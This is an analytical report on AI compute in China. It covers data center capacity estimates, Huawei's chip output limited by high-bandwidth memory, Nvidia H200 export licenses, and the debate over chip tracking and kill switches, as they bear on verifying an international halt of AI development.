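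One anonymous source can also change an estimate considerably. According to Tom's Hardware, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the AI developer Z.ai had finished a 1 GW data center using only Chinese chips and had switched part of it on. If the site had a full gigawatt of computing equipment as efficient as Horinger's, it would hold about 480,000 H100e, more than a quarter of ChinaTalk's count of chips inside China. The source did not name the chip supplier, and the report does not establish how much equipment is running. The Galaxy campus's two tenants remain unnamed even though SemiAnalysis toured the site.

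### How Epoch AI measured Horinger

Epoch AI's November 2026 study of Huawei's Horinger campus combines several of these kinds of evidence. Epoch counted and measured the cooling units on four buildings, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and inferred a capacity of 286 MW, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. The substation can deliver 304 MW and the backup generators 230 MW, which roughly supports the estimate.

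The buildings are probably not full. Epoch AI assumed that servers occupy about 76% of the racks, the reported rate for the whole Horinger area. Applying that rate to 286 MW gives 217 MW, almost exactly Epoch AI's projection for all four buildings in operation. Three were running by August 2026, with an estimated 170 MW. If their racks were full, the compute would be about 107,000 H100e instead of 81,000.

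Epoch AI converted the campus's power into a number of chips using Huawei's estimated sales, allowing for a delay between sale and installation. It estimated 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. This assumes that the campus uses Huawei's chips, which Huawei has good reason to do, but the images don't show which chips are installed. With Nvidia's newest chips, the same power would support more than twice as much compute.

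The cooling model's estimate of capacity could in theory be off by a factor of two in either direction, but Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4. For Horinger, that means roughly 120 to 240 MW, or 58,000 to 113,000 H100e if it uses the assumed chips.

Epoch AI reported that Horinger had 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, the world's largest data center, which Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI runs in Tennessee. Epoch AI now lists Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100e, which would make the share 5.5%, so the 7% probably reflects an earlier, smaller estimate of Colossus 2's compute. Horinger has less compute because it has about 14% of the power of Colossus 2 and its chips deliver about 40% as much compute per megawatt.

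### Hiding a data center

A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 130 MW. The chips draw 700 watts each, or 70 MW in all, and other parts of the servers draw most of the rest. Epoch AI's data on a Microsoft site in Texas, which has 19 MW for 12,963 H100s, imply 147 MW for a cluster this size, including other computing equipment. Cooling and other building systems add roughly another 30%.

Newer chips need less power for the same compute. The cloud company CoreWeave runs a site in Dalton, Georgia, that has 32,000 H100e of Nvidia B300 chips in 28 MW. At that ratio, 100,000 H100e would need 87 MW. Better algorithms reduce the power needed further, because they achieve the same results with less compute. China's own chips need more power, and at Horinger's ratio 100,000 H100e takes 210 MW. A secret site would therefore be easier to hide if it ran on smuggled Nvidia chips.

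An operator could also divide the 87 MW among ten sites of about 9 MW each, well below the size at which Epoch AI's coverage becomes patchy. Training one model across all ten would require software that works over slow connections between sites, but running a separate copy of a finished model at each site would not. Dispersal is therefore a bigger problem for a halt that covers inference.

A data center could also be hidden in a heavy industrial plant. An electric arc furnace melting 150 tons of steel uses about as much power as a 100 MW data center, according to IFP. A converted steelworks or aluminum smelter would already have the substation and transmission lines, and its heat would look less suspicious. Inspectors might have to visit every aluminum smelter, as Scher and colleagues suggest, but the servers would be obvious to anyone inside.

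Little public evidence suggests that China is hiding its largest commercial sites. Huawei announced the Horinger campus, and nearby streetlamps advertise "China's Cloud Valley". Scher and colleagues also doubt that large data centers with buried power lines exist today, because satellite images would have shown the digging. The lack of evidence is less reassuring about military sites, because their builders would have tried to leave none. Still, a big site takes a year or more to build, so if an emergency halt were ordered without warning, most data centers would belong to owners who had no reason to hide them from it. The main exceptions would be data centers with smuggled chips, which their owners already have a reason to hide.

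### What MIRI's researchers consider feasible

Appendix D of MIRI's draft agreement gives deadlines for finding clusters, starting with the largest. The table adds the time a cluster of each size would need to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP for a training run.

| Cluster size (H100e) | Deadline for registering it | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Usefulness of satellites to foreign verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
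| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | High |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | Limited |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days | None |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years | None |

Power monitoring is not useful to foreign verifiers for data centers smaller than 1,000 H100e. For those, Scher and colleagues rely mainly on sales records, inspections, whistleblowers and surveillance of the black market.

These deadlines run from the start of an agreement that China has joined. By then, governments should already be tracking everything above 1,000 H100e. In an emergency without such an agreement, "Day 1" could be many months away.

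Scher and colleagues also expect authorities to secure most chips quickly, because most are in a few large facilities. They base this on cluster sizes in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which leaves out most of the world's capacity. Large clusters are easier to find, so the data may understate how many chips are in small clusters.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centers, because few companies make the chips and because distributed training could let many small sites work as one. Physical inspections could begin immediately if the host country allowed them, whereas most of the other methods they review need years of development. In China, the chips that would be most useful to track are also the hardest to track, because Huawei and the Chinese government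 hold the records for domestic chips and smugglers try to hide where imported ones go.

### What outsiders could find within days

Without China's help, a coalition could probably list the largest dedicated sites, those above about 100 MW, within days. Horinger, Zhangbei and the Galaxy campus are already publicly known, and new images could show whether their cooling systems were running. American intelligence agencies presumably know of more sites than Epoch AI does, but how many more is secret.

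Sites of roughly 10 to 100 MW are harder to identify. Many are probably in the ten official clusters, which narrows the search. Horinger, for example, has more than 30 computing buildings within three kilometers. Within days or weeks, analysts could flag the buildings with dense cooling, but they would often need documents or an informant to tell AI chips from ordinary servers, or one tenant from another.

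Smaller clusters in universities, offices and shared data centers would mostly remain unknown, as would any large site inside a working factory.

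## Chinese-made AI chips and state computing programs

Of the compute that a halt does not cover, chips that China designs and makes itself are the hardest for other governments to restrict. A Huawei chip in Inner Mongolia has no foreign vendor or operator that another government could pressure, and its sale needed no foreign license.

Many Chinese AI chips contain parts made by foreign companies. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C found processors from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, both South Korean. Cutting off new parts would slow future production but would not stop the chips already installed.

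In April 2026, ChinaTalk counted 904,000 H100e of Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei alone will produce about 880,000 H100e in 2026, so the stock could almost double in about a year.

### From silicon wafer to finished chip

An AI chip combines processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies them with data. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, prints the processor dies on silicon wafers. A memory company makes HBM by stacking thin memory dies. A packaging company mounts the processor dies and HBM on a base with thousands of tiny connections. The slowest of these steps limits how many chips Huawei can finish.

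Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so SMIC has to print fine patterns in several passes on older ones, and fewer of its dies work. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, which is probably why Huawei went from two dies of about 665 mm² in the 910C to two of about 400 mm² in its successor, the Ascend 950. Ascend chips also take longer to make, at around eight months from wafer to packaged chip compared with three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to a JP Morgan estimate reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

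Even so, SMIC probably has enough capacity. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, put SMIC's advanced production at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. They calculated that a single-digit percentage of this could produce more than a million Ascend dies. Exame's *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030* (2026) cites a much lower Nikkei Asia estimate of under 20,000 wafers a month for all of China. If Nikkei is right, SMIC has far less spare capacity, though Patel and colleagues think Huawei would need at most 20,000 wafers a month to make millions of dies.

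China is strong in chip packaging because its firms have done this work for the world's chipmakers for decades. Even so, Epoch AI assumes that a fifth of Huawei's chips in 2024 and 2025 failed at this step. Each failure can waste good memory as well as good dies.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits China's output of AI chips. China makes plenty of ordinary memory but very little HBM, so Huawei has depended on a stockpile. Chinese firms bought about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls took full effect at the end of 2024. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of the controls and their enforcement. Patel and colleagues calculated that the stockpile was enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. They expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for another 250,000 to 300,000 chips. They estimated that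 with unlimited memory Huawei could have made more than 5 million chips that year, at least 17 times as many as CXMT's output would support.

Later evidence also suggests that memory is the limit. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reports that in October 2026 CXMT was preparing to make HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, even though only 20% to 30% of its output met specifications, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. A company would be unlikely to accept such losses unless its customers were desperate. TrendForce reports that the price of one version of the Ascend 950 rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000. According to Patel and colleagues, when Beijing asked Washington to relax export controls in 2025, it asked for HBM, not lithography machines or access to TSMC.

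Huawei's supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is less clear. Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November 2026, yet Huawei was shipping it without naming the manufacturer. Some analysts claim that Huawei is building its own memory factories with SwaySure, a state-controlled company. Huawei denies this, according to *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026). If the claims are true, forecasts based on CXMT's output may be too low.

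### How many chips Huawei can make

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated Huawei's production from how many chips each source of memory could support. The last column below counts each Ascend 950 as about half an H100, following Epoch AI's rating, and assigns the rest of Epoch AI's total to the 910C.

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
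| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Huawei's output adds up to 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100 equivalents. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, but its chips are much faster, so they amount to 23 million H100 equivalents. Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, and no more than 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges. The smuggling estimates are the weakest part of the calculation. Epoch AI derived them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls them highly speculative.

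Half of the chips are 950PRs, which use cheaper memory with less bandwidth. A year earlier, Patel and colleagues had called such memory unsuitable for leading language models and predicted that Huawei could not make even a million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Huawei then partly worked around the HBM shortage by designing the 950PR to read a user's prompt before the model starts to answer, which is the part of the work where slow memory does the least harm.

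Huawei should use up its foreign stockpile in 2026, and its output will then depend on Chinese HBM and whatever it can smuggle. Epoch AI expects that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, when it would reach about 1 million H100e a year. This scenario excludes chips like the 950PR, which use slower Chinese memory. With those included, Huawei's chips with Chinese memory come to roughly 500,000 H100e in 2026, or 2% of Nvidia's output, so 1% is probably too low an estimate if Huawei lost all its foreign suppliers. Huawei's published roadmap has no more chips with slow memory through 2029, though a severe enough shortage could change that.

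Huawei's share of AI chip production matters for judging who is ahead in AI, but the number of chips it makes matters more for an emergency halt. Although its 2026 output is small beside Nvidia's, it would fill almost eleven campuses the size of Horinger.

### Huawei's roadmap and faster forecasts

Huawei planned to release the Ascend 950PR in early 2026, the 950DT at the end of 2026, the 960 in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). The 960 and 970 should each be twice as fast as the previous generation. SMIC's next process will fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area, so most of the fourfold gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Epoch AI expects the 970 to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024.

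McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, points out in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the first chip on Huawei's roadmap, the Ascend 950, is slower on paper than the 910C. He thinks this may be because TSMC secretly made most or all of the earlier chips' dies and SMIC cannot match them in volume. McGuire argues for keeping export controls, so he has a reason to stress Huawei's weakness, but he also calculated a scenario that favors Huawei. In it, Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, double his median forecast, and its output still falls from about 4% of Nvidia's to 2%. But 4 million Ascend 950s would add about 2 million H100e to China's stock in one year.

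Other Chinese companies make AI chips in smaller numbers than Huawei. Cambricon shipped an estimated 142,000 in 2025, Iluvatar CoreX had reportedly delivered about 52,000 by the middle of that year, and Biren says customers have deployed more than 10,000, according to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026). Cambricon and Huawei both need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from CXMT, so when it is scarce, more chips from Cambricon can mean fewer from Huawei. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of that HBM falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028. If the other companies used their share as efficiently as Huawei, all Chinese chips with Chinese HBM would total about 1.5 million H100 equivalents in 2028, compared with 1 million for Huawei alone.

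Forecasts of much faster growth usually start from plans for new factories. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC wants to raise its advanced production to 100,000 wafers a month within two years and 500,000 by 2030, and that Huawei is adding two factories. China is not yet short of this capacity, so the new factories would not raise AI chip output unless memory production grows as fast. In an optimistic scenario for memory from Epoch AI, China makes 18 times as many HBM wafers at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, close to the world's total stock at the end of 2025.

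The Chinese government's own target is much lower, at 9,800 exaFLOP/s of AI compute by 2030, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). If officials are counting 16-bit operations, that equals about 10 million H100s for all chips in China, including imported ones. China had 2,592 exaFLOP/s at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year, according to Pogled.info's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса*, a Bulgarian article that relays official figures. Reaching the target would take growth of only about 37% a year. Either the planners are being cautious or they also doubt that the chips will be available.

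### Linking weak chips into strong systems

Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs with optical cables to work as one machine, whereas a standard Nvidia rack links 72 chips. According to Tom's Hardware, the system delivers about 300 petaFLOP/s but draws nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia systems. If that speed refers to 16-bit arithmetic, one CloudMatrix is about as fast as 300 H100s.

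The approach works best for running finished models. Cunningham estimates that one CloudMatrix is about the right size to serve a model as large as DeepSeek's V4. Generating text often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, and he calculates that three to five Ascends can replace one of Nvidia's recent B300 chips for this work. DeepSeek's founder, in a leaked talk with investors, put the ratio at four to one and said the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham thinks this would be enough to handle DeepSeek's current paid traffic. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's production with only Chinese HBM would be 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028 when measured by total memory bandwidth, instead of 1%.

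Chinese-made chips complicate a halt that covers inference. By Cunningham's figures, a Huawei CloudMatrix uses a little over half a megawatt, far too little for satellite analysts to notice. In his high scenario, McGuire estimates that Huawei could have made almost 5,000 of them by 2027. Each could keep a copy of a dangerous model running. Chips from Cambricon, Biren and others could run more copies, though their software and connections differ too much for them to easily train one model together.

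Training is harder because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results, and one slow or broken machine can hold up all the others. Cunningham estimates that matching one Nvidia GB300 in training takes eight to ten Ascends. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but went back to Nvidia after Huawei's own engineers could not complete a run.

The delivery company Meituan says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham estimates that the training took about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, and would have needed around 33 days. He infers from Meituan's description of the chips' memory that they were probably Huawei's old 910B or something similar. Meituan has not published how long the run took or how often it failed, and nobody outside the company can verify the claim. The account is at least technically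 consistent, and the finished model is competent but well behind the best models.

DeepSeek and Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, still seem to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. But a coalition could not safely assume that Chinese chips are useful only for inference. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could do the main training run for a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3 in about seven weeks, with a range of 33 to 146 days depending on breakdowns and efficiency. The same number of Nvidia GB300s would need about five days. A one-week halt ordered halfway through the Chinese cluster's run would only delay it if Beijing joined, and would have no effect if Beijing refused.

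Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is supposed to connect up to 8,192 chips. At that size, distant chips have to share connections that may become congested, and Huawei has not published the figures that would show how severe the congestion is. Epoch AI considers large systems the area where Huawei is most competitive but sees too little evidence that they make up for its weaker chips.

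### What the Chinese state builds and pays for

The Chinese government wants companies to get more out of the chips they have. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, in DigiChina's *Forum*, attributes this emphasis to US export controls. The main project is a national integrated computing network, meant to connect data centers across the country and send each job to a suitable one. In April 2026 the leadership made it one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside water, electricity and logistics, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). By June, China had built more than 70 data links between computing hubs and major regions and had approved 17 regional nodes.

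The network builds on an older program called "East Data, West Computing", which steers data centers toward eight national hubs, including one in Ulanqab. Many of the hubs are in regions with cheap land and electricity. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) reports that local authorities give companies vouchers for subsidized computing time, state funds invest in chipmakers and AI start-ups, and several cities have set up AI laboratories. RAND also found waste, including chips that went to companies unable to use them efficiently. Officials also press companies to buy Chinese chips.

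State-owned telecom companies are among the largest builders. China Mobile says it has contracts for more than 7 GW of AI data centers, according to China Daily. At Horinger's ratio of power to compute, 7 GW would support about 3.3 million H100e, more than ChinaTalk's estimate for all Chinese compute in April. But the contracted data centers may not be finished, and Huawei would need several years at its 2026 production rate to fill them. Global Times' *Can China's chips power its AI boom?* describes a smaller but firmer sign of demand, China Telecom's tender for 5,248 AI servers. At eight chips per server, a common arrangement, that would be about 42,000 chips.

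A government spokesperson expects 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new investment in China's computing networks between 2026 and 2030, mainly from companies, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026).

### Would pooled compute be easier to halt?

China's unified computing power network would help Beijing find its AI systems if it decided to stop them. A 2025 plan called for a common identification system for computing resources by 2026, according to CGTN's *China unveils plan for unified computing power network* (2025). In September 2026 the industry ministry said it had achieved coordinated monitoring of computing power nationwide, China Daily reports. China reportedly has 52 AI computing centers with more than 10,000 AI chips each, and a government that already has a list of them could contact the operators within hours.

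The network could also make a pause in training fairly routine, because its scheduler is meant to rank jobs by urgency. An expert quoted by China Daily (2026) compares remote surgery to a vehicle in an emergency lane and says that training large models can wait in line. In principle, officials could give training the lowest priority while hospital jobs keep running. Inference would be harder to sort, because a system that only assigns chips may be unable to distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless chatbot.

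The scheduler probably does not control the machines that matter most. In 2025 the national platform included subplatforms from only 10 provinces and municipalities, according to China Daily. Zhang (2026) reported in *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* that the planning agency says market forces will play the decisive role in the network. Alibaba and ByteDance may have little reason to give a public platform control of their training clusters. Monitoring a company's total capacity is also much easier than knowing which model is running on it. For a halt within hours, Beijing would probably rely on older powers, such as calling the companies' executives or telling the state-owned grid companies to cut the electricity.

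Better connections between data centers could make a partial halt less effective. Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power* summarizes an article by a Chinese network scientist, who reports that AI training across sites 2,000 kilometers apart reached 98% of the efficiency of a single site in tests. Nobody independent appears to have confirmed this, and the tests may have been much smaller than a frontier training run. If the method works at scale, an operator who lost one site could continue at another. A foreign government would then achieve less by disabling Horinger, since only Beijing could order every site to stop at once.

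## Imported Nvidia chips in China and the fear of remote kill switches

Unlike Huawei, Nvidia has to obey the US government. If Nvidia could switch off the chips it has sold to China, an emergency halt could include data centers in Inner Mongolia without Beijing's help. The company says it cannot do this, and no public evidence contradicts it. Chinese regulators, who also want Chinese companies to buy from Huawei, have still cited the possibility as a reason to distrust American chips.

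### Legal sales up to the H20

The United States has tightened its rules on AI chips several times since 2022, and Nvidia twice responded by designing chips that stayed just within the limits. ChinaTalk relied mostly on Epoch AI's sales data to count the chips China bought legally before the H200.

| Chip | Maker | Legal sales to China | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
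| MI250X | AMD | Until October 2022 | 3,000 | 600 |
| A800 | Nvidia | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | Nvidia | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | Nvidia | After October 2023, until April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| MI308X | AMD | Same period as the H20 | 32,500 | 21,500 |

The rows add up to almost 2 million chips, or about 460,000 H100e. Some of the A100s are about six years old and may no longer work.

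The October 2022 rules restricted chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but almost the same arithmetic speed as the chips they replaced. BIS restricted both a year later. The H800s are probably the most useful chips in the table for training. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train its V3 model, and China bought enough for more than fifty clusters of that size.

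H20s account for three-quarters of the chips but less than half of the computing power in H100 equivalents (H100e), because they do arithmetic slowly. In April 2025 the US government blocked H20 sales without a license. In July it promised to grant licenses (Hawkins, 2025, *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 restrictions "a negotiating chip" in trade talks with Beijing.

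Sales barely recovered. Nvidia reported no H20 revenue from China for the quarter that ended in July 2025, though a few customers already had licenses (Fortune, 2025). In the next quarter, the H20 brought in only about $50 million, according to a summary of the *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*. At an assumed price of $12,000 per chip, that is about 4,000 chips.

### How many H200s Washington approved and China received

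The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, so each one counts as one H100e, or almost seven H20s. President Trump agreed to allow sales to approved Chinese customers in December 2025, and a BIS rule followed in January. Applicants had to show that the exports would not reduce the supply of chips to American customers, that the buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent US laboratory had tested the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold for US use, and the chips faced a 25% tariff when they entered the United States on their way to China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

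In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published data on export licenses. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reports that companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,868. ByteDance and Tencent could each buy about 75,000 chips from Nvidia and a similar number from AMD. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Alibaba was cleared to buy 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it wanted. The approved models were Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, which is about a third faster at arithmetic. If all of the approved chips had arrived, they would have added at least 880,000 H100e, nearly twice what China had legally imported until then.

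Very few H200s reached China at first. About ten companies had clearance to buy them by May, but none had received any, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. In mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that this included exports to Hong Kong.

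The first known large deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 H200s each, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that by November several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. If "several" means three to six, the total is 30,000 to 60,000 chips.

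Nvidia's accounts suggest a higher number. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the three months to October 25, 2026, about 2% of its $107.6 billion in data-center revenue. At $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips. China's share was below 1% in the previous quarter, when Nvidia's total revenue was $96 billion, so that quarter adds fewer than 40,000 chips. Financial Express warns that these figures may include Hopper chips other than the H200, and some of the chips may have gone to Hong Kong. The mainland therefore probably has between 30,000 and 135,000 H200s, which would add 2% to 8% to the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counted in China in April.

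Nvidia said on November 17 that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, and gave no reason. Its forecast for the next quarter assumes no data-center revenue from China, but this is weak evidence that there will be none, since its August forecast assumed the same and $2.4 billion of sales followed.

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, that about 600,000 H200s are in Hong Kong. Nvidia has booked far too little revenue to have sold them all, so most of them probably still belong to Nvidia or its distributors. They would increase the compute inside China by about a third if Beijing admitted them and Nvidia released them. The chips are idle in storage, and Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run them all. They would need almost 800 MW, at the 130 MW per 100,000 chips estimated earlier.

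ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with US rules. That is twice the total number of H20 chips sold. If the cards arrive, they would probably matter more for a halt on inference than for one on training.

### Location reports, operating licenses and remote disabling

The argument about kill switches covers three different technologies, and only one of them is known to exist in AI chips on sale.

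| Technology | What the chip does | If the owner disconnects it from the internet | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location reporting | Sends data that show roughly where it is | The reports stop and the chip keeps running | In use on over 100,000 Nvidia chips |
| Operating license | Runs only while it holds a valid permit | The chip stops when the permit expires | A proposal, with no known product |
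| Remote disabling | Stops when it receives a command | The command never arrives | Nvidia denies that its chips allow it |

Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built location software that customers could choose to install. The product, Fleet Intelligence, has been generally available since May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*. A program on the server collects data about the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The program cannot control the chips.

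The location check relies partly on how long messages take to travel, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 km away and cannot be in mainland China. An owner can delay the answer, but that only makes the chip look farther away. The server also needs proof that the answer comes from the right chip. Fleet Intelligence can cryptographically prove a chip's identity for Nvidia's two newest generations, but not for Hopper chips such as the H20 and H200.

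Nvidia made the software compulsory on November 30, 2026, for neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia also plans to inspect sites in person, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it has not said how it would punish a company that refuses. The 100,000 chips covered so far are less than 2% of the number Nvidia will make in 2026 alone. If coverage grew, the data could help authorities find chips in places like Johor, but it would be of little help in China, where owners can leave the software off and foreign officials cannot enter the buildings.

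*Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed operating licenses for chips. A secure component would allow a chip to run only while it held a valid license, which the vendor or a regulator would have to renew periodically. A government could then stop a chip by refusing the renewal, even if the owner had taken it offline. Barnett and colleagues found in 2025 that no functional prototypes of such usage controls existed, and Nvidia has announced none since.

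The renewal period would determine how useful licenses would be in an emergency. If each license lasted 90 days and renewal dates were spread evenly, refusing all renewals would stop only about 8% of chips in the first week. With daily licenses, every chip would stop within a day, but a fault in the licensing system could then shut down every hospital and bank that relied on the chips.

"Kill switch" usually means a way to disable a chip remotely. It would take effect within seconds, but only if the command reached the chip and the chip executed it. A Chinese operator could keep the command from reaching its chips by keeping its cluster off the internet or blocking unexpected traffic.

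### The dispute over the H20

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to make sure that advanced AI chips have not been diverted to countries such as China. Its sponsors wanted to stop smuggling, but Chinese officials treated it as a warning about legally sold chips too.

On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after the US government agreed to let H20 sales resume, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia. It told the company to explain the risk of backdoors in the H20 chip and to submit supporting documents. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and said American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies as mature.

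Neither point is evidence that the H20 has a kill switch. The bill had not become law and would have applied to future exports. The experts' alleged claim was about what Nvidia could build. The regulator did not identify a specific flaw in the H20.

Nvidia denied the allegation. In a blog post that August, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. He argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers could exploit. He distinguished such a switch from software for finding or wiping a lost phone, which the owner chooses to use.

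Outsiders cannot fully check Nvidia's denial because much of a chip's design and firmware (the low-level software that controls it) is secret. But Nvidia had strong commercial reasons not to build a kill switch, since a customer who found one would stop buying. Nvidia could in principle write new firmware that disabled a chip, but a Chinese owner would have to install it.

The Chip Security Act does not require a kill switch. Under the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, even regular audits of a data center count as a "chip security mechanism". *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the text and objects that periodic inspections give owners time to move chips before inspectors arrive. The Commerce Department would have a year after enactment to require such a mechanism. The bill also directs the department to study further safeguards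 against misuse and theft, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Chinese officials could suspect that the study would eventually recommend remote disabling.

The chip industry has said publicly that tracking may not work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing from Nvidia in writing. His account became more believable two weeks later, when Nvidia made its own tracking software compulsory for foreign neoclouds.

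Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on December 3, 2026, the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to add the bill to the annual defense package. Congress still has to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century. The package would also include the AI Overwatch Act, which aims to block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months.

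### How Beijing restricts purchases

Beijing has restricted foreign chips mostly through private instructions to companies, so most of the evidence comes from anonymous sources. In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that officials had advised companies against using H20s, particularly for government work. A month later, according to the Financial Times, the Cyberspace Administration told the largest technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia designed for China. In October the same newspaper reported that customs officers at major ports had since begun checking shipments for Nvidia chips.

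Data centers built with public money face a stricter rule. Reuters reported in November 2025 that new projects with any state funding could use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case on projects further along.

China also used competition law to put pressure on Nvidia. Fortune reported that Chinese officials were asking whether Nvidia discriminated against Chinese customers by complying with US export controls, and that Beijing often uses antitrust measures to retaliate against those controls.

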